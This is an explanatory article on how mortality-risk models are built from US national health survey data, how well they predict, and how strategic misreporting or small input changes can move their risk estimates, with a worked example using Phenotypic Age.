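# Adversarial robustness of mortality-risk models trained on national health surveys

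## How mortality-risk models are built from national health surveys

A mortality-risk model uses facts about people, such as age, smoking habits and blood test results, to estimate their probability of dying within a stated time or to rank them by risk of death. Researchers have trained many such models on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Government statisticians later match the participants to death records to produce a linked mortality file. Life insurers and developers of health tools build or test similar models, sometimes on the same data.

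Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's predictions remain reliable when someone deliberately alters its inputs or training data. It matters for mortality models because people supply many of the inputs themselves, and their answers may go unchecked. No study seems to have tested an attack directly on a survey-trained mortality model, so most of the evidence on robustness comes from hospital-record models, other tabular data (rows and columns, here one row per person) and insurance audits. There is direct evidence on how the survey-trained models work and how well they predict.

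### From the interview to the death record

A 58-year-old woman who joined NHANES in 2003, for example, would have answered an interviewer's questions at home about her diet, physical activity and any diabetes. At a mobile examination centre, staff would then have measured her height, weight and blood pressure and drawn blood to test for substances such as cholesterol and heavy metals. The measurements guard against some of the errors in interviews. People tend to understate their weight and overstate their height, so obesity rates based on answers alone come out too low, according to *NHANES August 2021–August 2023 Data Released with Obesity Report* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the survey.

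A survey participant's answers and measurements fill one row of a table. The outcome column comes from the National Death Index, a central database of deaths in the United States since 1979. CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (2026) links participants to the index, and its newest linkage follows them to 31 December 2022. The center compares Social Security number, name, date of birth, sex and state of residence. If a participant gave a full Social Security number and a death record has the same nine digits, the center links the two records as long as more than half of the other available identifiers agree.

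Many participants never gave a usable number, and names and dates contain mistakes, so statisticians also match every record probabilistically. For each identifier, they estimate M, the probability that two records agree on it when they belong to the same person, and U, the probability that they agree when they belong to different people. An agreement adds log₂(M/U) to the pair's score, and a disagreement adds log₂((1 − M)/(1 − U)), which is normally negative. A shared birth month therefore adds little to the score, since about one in twelve strangers shares it, while a shared rare surname adds a lot.

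The Center then converts the score into a probability. In its worked example, about 20,000 of 1,000,000 candidate pairs are true matches, so the odds of a match before any comparison are 20,000 to 980,000, or −5.61 on the log₂ scale. A pair that scores 8.4 has odds of 2^(8.4 − 5.61), or about 6.9 to 1, a probability of 0.87. A pair that scores −2.5 has a probability below 0.004. When both records include a Social Security number, the Center adjusts the probability again using the number's last four digits. It accepts links with a probability above 0.855, the cut-off that minimized its estimate of false links and missed matches combined, so it would narrowly accept the first pair.

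Across all the surveys in the linkage, the National Center for Health Statistics estimates that 0.09% of links are false and that the procedure misses 1.48% of true matches. For NHANES 1999–2018, it linked 12,041 of 59,064 eligible adults to a death record. If the overall error rates hold for NHANES, the file counts about 180 people who died as alive and about 11 living people as dead. Participants are presumed alive if no death record was found, so someone who emigrated and died abroad remains coded as alive indefinitely. The Center suggests that analysts consider dropping people whose calculated age has passed 100. CDC also reports that a small number of participants presumed dead in the 2015 file are presumed alive in the 2019 file.

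The outcome label also depends on when follow-up ends. In a model that predicts death within five years, a participant who dies within five years of the examination is labeled 1, and one who survives longer is labeled 0. If a man was examined in 2013 and was still alive when follow-up stopped at the end of 2015, his five-year outcome is unknown, and statisticians call his record censored. The analyst can leave him out or choose a model that uses the period for which his survival is known.

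Researchers who want the 2022 linkage must apply to work in a restricted data centre. The public files still use the 2019 linkage. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Death Index* page, synthetic values replace the follow-up time or the cause of death in some of the public records, but never whether the person died. Even so, the linked data are heavily used. The agency's *Linked Mortality Files Citation List* (2026) has 48 entries for NHANES dated 2025, most of them studies of a single risk factor.

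### Survey weights

NHANES deliberately recruits more people from some groups than their share of the population, so that estimates for those groups are precise enough to use. Each participant therefore carries a weight, the number of people in the country whom he or she represents. CDC's *Weighting* module sets out the calculation, which starts from

base weight = 1 / [Pr(area) × Pr(segment of the area) × Pr(household) × Pr(person)]

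where each term is the probability of selection at that stage. Statisticians then raise the weights of those who took part to make up for similar people who did not, and finally scale everything to match Census Bureau totals by age, sex and ethnic group.

The correction for non-response must account for a large share of the people selected. In 2015–2016 the survey selected 15,327 people, of whom 9,971 completed the interview and 9,544 the examination. Participation has fallen over the decades. The interview response rate was 86% for the 1988–1994 survey and 52% for 2017–2018, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)* page. CDC's *Unweighted Response Rates for NHANES August 2021* table shows that only 65.6% of households answered even the short screening questions in the cycle from August 2021 to August 2023, compared with 94.3% in 2015–2016. Weights can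 correct for these losses only to the extent that the people who took part resemble those who refused.

Leaving out the weights noticeably changes simple estimates. Non-Hispanic Black participants made up 21.4% of the 2015–2016 interview sample but 11.9% after weighting. CDC shows that the estimated prevalence of hypertension was 35.9% without weights and 32.1% with them among all adults, and 33.4% and 23.1% among Hispanic adults. The unweighted sample over-represents older Hispanic adults.

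The gap between the sample and the population can be even larger for mortality. *Toward practical screening of mortality risk* (Lin, Lin and Chuang, 2026) used data from 9,957 NHANES participants aged 40 and over from 1999–2004, of whom 1,293 (13.0%) died within five years. Weighting the sample gives roughly 109 million survivors and 7.3 million deaths nationally, a death rate of about 6.3%. The unweighted rate is about twice the national rate, probably in large part because the survey oversampled older people.

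An unweighted model does not necessarily double every person's predicted risk. A 75-year-old's risk does not depend on how many 75-year-olds the survey recruited, so a model that includes age and fits it well can still predict that risk correctly. Weights matter when the model omits or poorly fits a variable related to the chance of being in the sample. In Lin and colleagues' models, the calibration intercept, ideally 0, moved from −0.18 in the raw sample to −0.43 with weights for logistic regression, but only from −0.09 to −0.14 for boosted trees. Ignoring the geographic clustering of participants also leads analysts to understate standard errors, as *Concepts (D)*, an online teaching chapter on survey data, explains using NHANES as its example.

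### The families of models

Logistic regression is the simplest in common use. It multiplies each input x by a coefficient b, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

In a logistic regression model, each extra unit of an input shifts the log-odds of death by the same amount, whatever the input's starting value. This makes the model easy to interpret, but the model cannot represent a U-shaped relationship, in which both low and high values are dangerous, unless the analyst builds one in.

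Survival models predict when death comes as well as whether it does, and they can use censored records. In the Cox proportional hazards model, the standard choice, the rate of dying at time t among those still alive is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)

Everyone shares the baseline rate h₀(t), and a person's characteristics multiply it by a factor that stays constant over time. The fit counts the man examined in 2013 as alive for two years and excludes him after that.

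A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether age is above 70 and whether serum albumin is below 35 grams per litre, and assigns a score to each final branch. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

The same squeezing function as in logistic regression turns F into a probability. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs of this kind. A random forest also combines many trees, but it grows them independently and averages their predictions. A tree model's prediction stays constant as an input changes, then jumps when the input crosses a threshold.

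Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function g after each layer. With a single hidden layer, and σ for the squeezing function,

p = σ(w · g(Wx + c) + d)

where training sets the numbers in W, w, c and d. Such a network changes its output smoothly or nearly so, and anyone who holds its parameters can calculate in which direction a small change in each input would push the risk.

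### How researchers score the models

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen person who survived. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The C-index extends the idea to survival times. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who died first, counting only pairs where it is known who died first.

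Both measures depend only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every risk would leave them unchanged. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed death rates. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% die. The ideal calibration slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. A negative intercept with a slope near 1 means that the model overstates risk.

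To act on a prediction, a user has to choose a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. Precision is the share of people above the threshold who die, and recall (or sensitivity) is the share of deaths that occur among people above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

### What the models achieve

*Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes IMPACT, the best-known NHANES model. The researchers used gradient boosted trees and data on 151 inputs from 47,261 participants in the 1999–2014 cycles, holding back a fifth of the sample for testing. A version with the 20 best inputs predicted death within five years among adults of all ages with an AUROC of 0.89. When they trained it on the 1999–2008 cycles and tested it on 2009–2014, it scored 0.88. The paper's main text doesn't mention survey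 weights. Lin and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.866 on their older sample with 134 candidate predictors.

Boosted trees outperformed linear models and neural networks on almost all of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, but the margin can be small. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, XGBoost scored 0.866 and logistic regression scored 0.858, with LightGBM and random forests in between. The choice of algorithm may affect robustness more than accuracy.

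Age accounts for most of these models' predictive performance. When Lin and colleagues trained on data from 1999–2002 and tested on data from 2003–2004, age alone gave an AUROC of 0.802, and a model with age, sex, physical activity and two blood markers gave 0.853. The gain over age alone was smaller in a sample of adults aged 20 and over. *Development and validation of deep learning- and ensemble learning-based biological ages* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates "biological age" from 30 inputs. In 24,985 NHANES participants, this estimate predicted death with an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.893 for actual age.

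A high AUROC over all adults is therefore weak evidence that a model can separate two people of the same age, the comparison a doctor or an underwriter often needs. IMPACT's results are consistent with this, since its five-year AUROC drops from 0.89 among all adults to 0.80 among those over 65. Age is also hard to falsify, so a model under attack could keep a respectable AUROC even if its predictions for particular people changed a lot.

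Inputs that are easy to falsify still carry a lot of information. Qiu and colleagues built one version of their score for the general public, using demographics, questionnaire answers and measurements people can take at home. Among women, this version reached 0.884, compared with 0.888 for a version built on laboratory tests and 0.903 for the model with all inputs. One of the ten most important inputs in the full five-year model was a questionnaire item on whether a person needs special healthcare equipment.

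The National Center for Health Statistics has gone further, with models whose inputs are almost all survey answers. In *Using the National Health Interview Survey Linked Mortality Files*, Davy, McCarty and colleagues drew on a different national survey, which has household interviews but no examinations. They trained four algorithms on 23,210 adults interviewed in 2000 and tested them on 23,739 interviewed in 2001, counting deaths up to 2019. Gradient boosting did best overall, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.60, and it misclassified 12.4% of people. The published figures imply that roughly one in five had died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong about 20% of the time. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two classes, predicted fewer deaths, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.46. The researchers kept only people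 with complete answers, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice, since real applicants and patients skip questions.

Predicting death within five years is harder because fewer people die in that time. At a threshold of 0.5, the full XGBoost model of Lin and colleagues had a precision of 63% but identified only 37% of the deaths. Lowering the threshold until precision fell to 40% raised recall to 68%.

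Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the weaker side of that study. In the 2003–2004 test, the five-variable model had a slope of 0.96, close to ideal, but an intercept of −1.74. That is a large overestimation on the log-odds scale, though Lin and colleagues call it modest. A person whom the model scores at 30% would have a real risk of about 7%. The likely cause is a training setting that gives deaths extra weight because they are rare, which helps the algorithm find them but inflates the probabilities. In a separate random test split, a standard correction reduced the error considerably but did not remove it.

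Few of these models have been tested on data from outside their own survey. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and found that it shared 14 of its 20 most important inputs with their NHANES model. They also report that the NHANES model predicted well on the British data. UK Biobank is a volunteer cohort, not a national survey based on a probability sample, and the participants in the comparison were aged 37 to 72. A recent multitask neural network, which learns to predict disease and death together, had a reported AUROC of 0.861 and C-index of 0.808 on NHANES, and 0.842 and 0.791 on UK Biobank. On NHANES, its AUROC fell from 0.886 for deaths within one year to 0.836 for deaths within five. These scores are lower than IMPACT's, though the samples differ too much for a fair comparison.

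### The vocabulary of adversarial robustness

All of these scores measure the models' performance on survey answers from people who had nothing to gain from a particular prediction. Suppose a man who sits at a desk all day wants a low risk score from the five-variable model of Lin and colleagues. The model uses his age, his sex, two blood markers of heart damage and strain, and his answer to a question about physical activity, which has four levels from sedentary to heavy work. If he ticks the most active level, his risk score will probably fall even though his health hasn't changed, because the model generally predicts lower risk for people who report more activity.

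His altered questionnaire is an adversarial example: an input changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong or more favourable output. If f is the model, x the honest input and x′ the altered one, he is looking for an x′ such that

f(x′) < f(x), with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every input j

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, either to each input or in total. Here it is zero for age, sex and the blood markers, and up to three levels for the activity question. A change must also be feasible, meaning that the altered data must still make sense. If the height, weight and body mass index on a form were inconsistent, the tampering would be evident.

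Manipulating the input of a finished model in this way is called evasion. Poisoning is manipulating the training data, for instance by changing death labels in a copy of the survey file before a developer downloads it. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget.

How much damage an attacker can do depends on what he knows about the model. With white-box access, he has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the inputs helps him most. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Qiu and colleagues put their risk scores on a public interactive website, which gives anybody at least black-box access. An attacker may also have neither kind of access and simply guess that reporting exercise looks good. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what he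 wants, what he knows about the model and what he can change. Without one, a claim that a mortality model is robust has no definite meaning, because the same model may withstand a guess about exercise and fail against someone who can try every combination of answers.

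## Why people answer differently when a model decides something about them

The people whose answers trained these models had little reason to lie. *Validity of Self-Reported Height, Weight, and Body Mass Index* (Merrill and Richardson, 2009) reports that NHANES pays its participants, gives them a report of their medical findings and keeps their answers confidential. None of this depends on what a participant says, whereas a life insurance applicant who admits to smoking usually pays more.

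A mortality-risk model learns how often people who gave a particular answer went on to die. That death rate becomes inaccurate when people start giving the answer for a different reason. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants smoke, and 5% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers will die within the model's time frame. If eight smokers deny it, the death rate among the 808 people who claim not to smoke is 2.03%, and the model's figure of 2% is still about right. If 100 deny it, the rate rises to 2.33%. The group's average is only slightly higher, but the model underestimates the risk of each of those 100 smokers by more than half.

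### What people report when little is at stake

Researchers can check NHANES answers about smoking against cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. *The Validity of Self-Reported Nicotine Product Use* (Yeager and Krosnick, 2010) compared the two for 17,661 adults examined between 2001 and 2008, whose blood was drawn just after the interview. About 29% said they had used a nicotine product in the previous five days. Another 1.17% denied it but had cotinine levels above the usual cut-off of 15 nanograms per millilitre. This group made up roughly 4% of everyone who either admitted nicotine use or tested positive, and about a quarter of the group lived with a smoker, whose smoke may have raised their levels.

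An older method counted 5.18% of the sample as apparent deniers. It compared the blood test with answers from the home interview, which took place weeks earlier and covered only cigarettes, so the count also included cigar smokers and people who had started smoking again between the interview and the test.

In the letter *Response to the Validity of Self-Reported Nicotine Product Use*, Hajek and Snuggs (2011) objected that smokers who are about to give a blood sample have a reason to be honest. They cited two studies in which 28% and 79% of pregnant smokers had claimed not to smoke. Yeager and Krosnick replied, below the letter, that the NHANES consent form did not list a cotinine test and that, according to a CDC official, participants did not know about it. They added that the two studies had asked women about their smoking months after the blood test. The reply largely answers the objection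 for NHANES, though a smoker about to give blood might suspect a nicotine test anyway.

Honesty about smoking varies by group and country. Among NHANES participants eligible for lung cancer screening, 89.5% of the current smokers identified by cotinine reported that they smoked, according to *Comparing cotinine and NNAL verification of self-reported smoking*. In the country of Georgia, *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* found that 83% of male smokers but only 39% of female smokers reported smoking. Disapproval of women who smoke may explain the difference, so people can have a motive to lie even when no money is involved.

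Answers about weight are also fairly accurate on average. In *Comparisons of Self-Reported and Measured Height and Weight, BMI, and Obesity Prevalence*, Flegal, Ogden and colleagues found that women in NHANES from 1999 to 2016 understated their weight by 1.37 kg and men by 0.08 kg. Men overstated their height by 1.36 cm and women by 0.87 cm. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in these averages. In Merrill and Richardson's data, underweight men overstated their weight by 3.7 kg and obese men understated theirs by 1.3 kg. Men of 80 and over overstated their height by almost 4 cm, probably because they did not realise how much they had shrunk.

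NHANES participants know that someone will weigh them later. In two other national surveys that take no measurements, the body mass index calculated from women's stated heights and weights was 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than in NHANES. Expecting to be measured may explain part of that gap, but Flegal and colleagues warn that the surveys also differ in design and in how they ask the question.

Misreporting is much more common among people hoping for a lung transplant, since clinics regard active smoking as an absolute bar. In *High prevalence of falsely declaring nicotine abstinence in lung transplant candidates*, almost 15% of candidates tested positive for cotinine, and about 85% of those who smoked or used nicotine products did not report it accurately. The gap between this and the 4% in NHANES is very large, but it overstates the effect of incentives, because smokers who admit it may never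 reach the evaluation, and patients with lung disease may under-report smoking anyway.

Studies that pay people to quit smoking also provide some evidence. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy*, a trial protocol, describes an earlier study in which claims of abstinence matched breath tests less well when researchers paid people for the claim than when they paid for a low breath reading. The protocol calls the overall evidence on such cheating limited and mixed. The section on life insurance covers insurers' measurements of misreporting among their applicants.

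### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between the designer of a decision rule and the person it classifies. Its opening example is a school that admits children partly on the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody will read.

The game has three parts:

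1. The designer publishes a rule f, which returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. A person with true features x considers every possible report y and picks the one with the highest benefit minus cost, Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)], where c(x, y) is the cost of reporting y when the truth is x.
3. The designer foresees this and chooses the f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h(x) is the correct decision on the person's true features.

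Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a person lies only if the cheapest acceptable report costs less than 2.

The same reasoning works in dollars. Imagine an insurer that turns a model's output into a health score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for people at lower risk. Applicants who score 50 or more save $3,000 over the life of the policy. Each point that an applicant gains by lying adds 3 percentage points to the chance of detection, and a detected liar loses the saving and pays a further $10,000. The expected gain from k false points is

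(1 − 0.03k) × 3,000 − 0.03k × 10,000 = 3,000 − 390k

Adding seven false points brings an expected gain of $270, but adding eight brings an expected loss of $120, so everyone with a true score from 43 to 49 lies and gets the cheaper policy. The insurer can respond by raising the threshold to 57. Applicants with a true score of 50 will then add the seven points they need, but those with a true score of 49 would need eight and will not lie. The cheaper policy again goes to everyone with a true score of at least 50 and to no one else, as the insurer intended.

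But now anyone with a true score from 50 to 56 has to lie to get the lower premium. For an applicant at 50, lying has an expected cost of $2,730 and saves $3,000. An applicant who refuses to lie pays the higher premium. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the threshold rises from 50 to 52, and proposes using the costs to qualified people as a separate measure of how good a rule is.

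The correction also depends on the insurer knowing how strongly applicants are deterred from lying. If it catches liars only half as often as it thinks, applicants benefit from adding up to 15 false points, and the threshold of 57 admits everyone with a true score of 42 or more. Real people are also less calculating than the game assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from the rational response. If many applicants never lie, raising the threshold mostly hurts honest applicants.

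Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The $390 per point in the example is a cost of this kind. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly correct. However, spammers constantly practice evading filters, while most people apply for life insurance only a few times.

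Hardt and colleagues argue that an insurer can't rely on keeping its rule secret to stop applicants from tailoring their answers, since details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also hides little about many questions on a health form, because applicants already know that smoking and heart disease count against them.

### False answers and real changes

People can also improve their score by changing how they live. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response to a model "improvement" if it changes the outcome for the better and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction. A smoker who quits lowers both his predicted risk and his real risk, because smoking causes deaths. If he keeps smoking but says he doesn't on the survey, only his predicted risk falls.

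An honest answer can still game the model if the feature correlates with death without causing it, as the need for special healthcare equipment in Qiu and colleagues' model probably does. Illness causes both the need for a walking frame and the higher risk of death, so a woman who gives up her frame and truthfully says that she no longer uses one has not become healthier, and may be more likely to fall.

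Many inputs are partly causal. Physical activity probably protects health, but illness also makes people less active, so the difference in death rates between active and sedentary participants overstates the benefit of taking up exercise. If a man starts walking every day, his predicted risk may fall by more than his real risk, even if he answers truthfully.

An insurer or public agency that sees answers improve would want to know how much of the change is false. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use the fact that a false report has no effect on what happens to the person afterwards. Their case is Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker members, so the insurers gain by recording extra diagnoses. The method needs comparison data from a setting where nobody has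 a reason to lie. It estimates the share of reported diagnoses that are false as

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

where τ′ is the effect of the diagnosis that the honest data predict for people reported to have it, τ is the effect that appears in the suspect data, and δ′ is the predicted effect for people reported not to have it. Suppose that in the honest data diabetes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a hospital stay for everyone, but members whom an insurer records as diabetic show an increase of only 8 points. The estimated misreporting rate is (10 − 8)/10, or 20%.

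Zapzalka and colleagues tested the method on Medicare data. For a life insurer, NHANES could in principle supply the honest data. But the method assumes that the condition has the same effect in both populations after adjustment for other recorded differences, and that no unrecorded factor distorts the comparison. The insurer might also wait years for an answer if the later outcome is death.

### Who can change which inputs

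Some inputs give people much more opportunity to manipulate a model than others. The difficulty ratings in this table are judgements about a typical application or clinic visit.

| Feature | Who can alter the recorded value | Cost of a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Almost nobody | High, because identity documents expose the lie |
| Smoking | Applicant, patient, or an agent who fills in the form | None without a nicotine test; otherwise a few days without nicotine |
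| Alcohol | Applicant, patient or agent | Very low, since blood tests miss much moderate drinking |
| Weight | Applicant, patient or agent | Low on a form; high if someone uses scales |
| Diagnoses | Applicant or patient, by leaving them out; clinician or insurer, by adding them | Low unless someone checks medical or prescription records |
| Self-rated health | Applicant or patient | None, since no record can disprove an opinion |
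| Blood pressure | Patient, by timing medication; clinician, by repeating or rounding a reading | Low to moderate |
| Laboratory values | Patient, by short-term changes in behaviour; anyone who handles the sample | Moderate for a short-term change; high for swapping a sample |
| Step counts | Anyone who wears or carries the device | Low, since another person can wear it |

Even with a laboratory test, an applicant who knows the date may be able to hide smoking by stopping beforehand. The test measures cotinine, which has a half-life of 15 to 20 hours, according to *Change of oral microbiome diversity by smoking across different age groups*, so it detects only recent nicotine use. Yeager and Krosnick note that many light smokers have raised levels for only two days after quitting, and many daily smokers for up to a week.

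A false answer takes little effort to give, but it can also change a model's prediction a lot. *Smoking, Cognitive Function and Mortality in a U.S. National Cohort Study* reported that high cotinine in older adults was associated with 2.3 times the odds of death, and that the odds ratio for self-reported smoking was somewhat higher. When people answer honestly, a free question can predict death about as well as a blood test, and a model trained on such answers will give the question a lot of weight.

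The attackers also differ in what they want and in how much they need to know.

| Actor | Preferred prediction | Knowledge of the model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance applicant | Lower risk, for a cheaper policy | Almost none |
| Insurance agent | Lower risk, to complete the sale and earn commission | Little; experience of past decisions helps |
| Patient | Higher risk to qualify for extra care; lower risk to qualify for a transplant | Little; clinics often explain the criteria |
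| Clinician | Higher or lower risk, depending on what the patient or employer stands to gain | Moderate; knowledge of the scoring rules |
| Data supplier, such as a laboratory or maker of step counters | Usually no preference about one person, but a paying client may have one | None for careless errors; substantial for a targeted change |
| Organisation that uses the model | Higher risk if it receives more money for sicker people; lower risk if it wants its customers to look healthy | Full, since it holds the model or its formula |

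Medicare Advantage shows how much an organisation can do with that access. Federal advisers projected that upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses or more severe ones, would cost the government $40 billion in 2025 (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Feature Selection*). The government's formula predicts spending rather than death, but it uses diagnoses much as a mortality-risk model does.

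Kaur and colleagues analyse a linear model in which feature j has weight θⱼ and a change of size aⱼ costs ½Hⱼaⱼ² when the cost of changing one feature does not depend on the others. The organisation gains most by setting

aⱼ = θⱼ / Hⱼ

An organisation that manipulates its data exaggerates a feature twice as much if the feature has twice the weight, and half as much if the feature is twice as hard to change. If each feature is equally hard to change for every organisation, every score rises by the same amount, the sum of θⱼ²/Hⱼ, where θⱼ is the weight of feature j and Hⱼ is the difficulty of changing it. This leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the predictions too high. The ranking gets worse when only some people or organisations manipulate their data.

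Kaur and colleagues show that removing the features that are easiest to falsify is generally not the best policy, though the US government has dropped some diagnoses from its healthcare payment formula for that reason. A feature that is easy to manipulate can be worth keeping if it predicts well and the remaining features are about as easy to manipulate. Removing it makes more sense when a substitute is harder to fake, such as a cotinine measurement in place of an answer about smoking. Their evidence is a set of proofs for linear models and a healthcare payment study with simulated upcoding, so it does not show which questions a mortality-risk model should drop.

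## How a small change in the inputs moves the predicted risk

Costs and penalties affect how far people bend their answers. How much a bent answer then moves the predicted risk depends on the model. The calculation is simplest for a linear score, the weighted sum of inputs inside both logistic regression and the Cox model:

s(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

If a man changes each input xⱼ by an amount δⱼ, his score changes by

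s(x + δ) − s(x) = b₁δ₁ + … + bₖδₖ

Suppose his perturbation budget lets him move input j by at most εⱼ in either direction. The term bⱼδⱼ can then go no lower than −|bⱼ|εⱼ. It gets there when he moves the input down by the full εⱼ if its coefficient is positive, or up by εⱼ if the coefficient is negative. He can do this for every input separately, so the largest fall he can achieve is

|b₁|ε₁ + |b₂|ε₂ + … + |bₖ|εₖ

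The largest possible rise in the score is the same size as the largest possible fall. A fall of D multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^−D in logistic regression and the predicted death rate by e^−D in a Cox model.

Small changes add up because the attacker chooses the direction of each one. If an attacker can change each of a logistic model's 20 inputs enough to shift the log-odds by 0.05, changing one input lowers a 10% risk to 9.6%, but changing all 20 lowers it to 3.9%. If the 20 changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out. The total shift would have a standard deviation of √20 × 0.05, or 0.22, enough to move the 10% risk to about 8.2% or 12.2%. With k inputs that matter equally, the worst-case shift is √k times the typical random shift.

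A budget can also cap the total change across all inputs. If it caps the sum of the absolute changes, measured on a common scale, the attacker moves the predicted risk most by changing only the input with the largest coefficient. This is more like lying a lot on one survey question than lying a little on 20.

### A worked example: Phenotypic Age

Phenotypic Age is a mortality score with published coefficients, so anyone can calculate the most that a small change in its inputs can move the predicted risk. Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, built it from NHANES III, the 1988–1994 survey. They had data on 42 clinical markers for 9,926 adults, with more than 23 years of follow-up. A penalised Cox regression, which drops inputs that add little, selected age and nine blood values. They then fitted a Gompertz model, in which a person's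 death rate grows exponentially over time.

The full formula appears in a *Correction* by Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2019). The score is

xb = −19.907 − 0.0336 × albumin + 0.0095 × creatinine + 0.1953 × glucose + 0.0954 × ln(C-reactive protein) − 0.0120 × lymphocyte percentage + 0.0268 × mean red cell volume + 0.3306 × red cell distribution width + 0.00188 × alkaline phosphatase + 0.0554 × white cell count + 0.0804 × age

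and the probability of death within ten years is

M = 1 − exp(−1.51714 × e^xb / 0.0076927)

Here 0.0076927 is γ, the monthly growth rate of the death rate, and 1.51714 is e^(120γ) − 1, where 120 is the number of months in ten years. A last step converts the risk into the age at which it would be typical:

Phenotypic Age = 141.50 + ln(−0.00553 × ln(1 − M)) / 0.09165

The table below shows the values for an example 60-year-old man. For six of his blood values, the fourth column gives the normal within-person variation, which is the standard deviation of repeated measurements on the same person, excluding laboratory error, as a percentage of their average. The altered values move each of the six by that percentage in the direction that lowers his predicted risk.

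| Input | Coefficient | Original | Normal variation | Altered | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (g/L) | −0.0336 | 42 | 3.2% | 43.3 | −0.045 |
| Glucose (mmol/L) | 0.1953 | 5.6 | 5.0% | 5.3 | −0.055 |
| Lymphocytes (% of white cells) | −0.0120 | 31 | 13.2% | 35.1 | −0.049 |
| Mean red cell volume (fL) | 0.0268 | 91 | 0.18% | 90.8 | −0.004 |
| Red cell distribution width (%) | 0.3306 | 12.7 | 0.64% | 12.6 | −0.027 |
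| White cells (thousands per µL) | 0.0554 | 6.9 | 13.1% | 6.0 | −0.050 |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 0.0095 | 80 | held fixed | 80 | 0 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/dL) | 0.0954 (on the logarithm) | 0.2 | held fixed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Alkaline phosphatase (U/L) | 0.00188 | 70 | held fixed | 70 | 0 |
| Age (years) | 0.0804 | 60 | held fixed | 60 | 0 |

The four blood-count figures come from *Biological Variation of Hematology Tests* (Lacher, Barletta and Hughes, 2012), which compared pairs of samples taken from NHANES participants a median of 17 days apart. The table uses the results for ages 50 to 69. The glucose figure is from *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation studies*, and the albumin figure is from an older list, Westgard's *Desirable Biological Variation Database specifications*.

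The man's original score is −8.015, which gives a ten-year risk of 6.3% and a Phenotypic Age of 55.0. The six changes lower the score by 0.230, the sum of |bⱼ|εⱼ. His risk falls to 5.0% and his Phenotypic Age to 52.5. Moving the same values the other way would raise the risk to 7.9%, and doubling the favourable changes would lower it to 4.0%.

*A new aging measure captures morbidity and mortality risk across diverse subpopulations* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) tested the score on NHANES participants from 1999–2010 and found that each extra year of Phenotypic Age was associated with a 9% higher death rate among people of the same age and sex. A real difference of 2.5 years would therefore compound to a death rate about 24% higher.

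The fall to 5.0% is a worst case, in which every value moves in the direction that lowers the man's predicted risk. If the six values varied independently, the standard deviation of his score would be 0.103, less than half the worst-case shift. A typical random shift would put his risk at about 5.7% or 7.0%, and chance alone would lower it to 5.0% or less in only about one in 77 tests. However, white cell count and lymphocyte percentage are not independent. An infection that raises the number of neutrophils, another type of white cell, also lowers the lymphocyte percentage, and both changes raise the score. If the two values always moved in opposite directions, the standard deviation would be 0.125.

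A person can't choose his albumin level, but he might be able to repeat a test and submit only the best result. With five independent tests, the best result would lower his score by 0.12 on average, giving a predicted risk of about 5.6%. That is half of the worst-case shift, and he could achieve it without knowing the formula.

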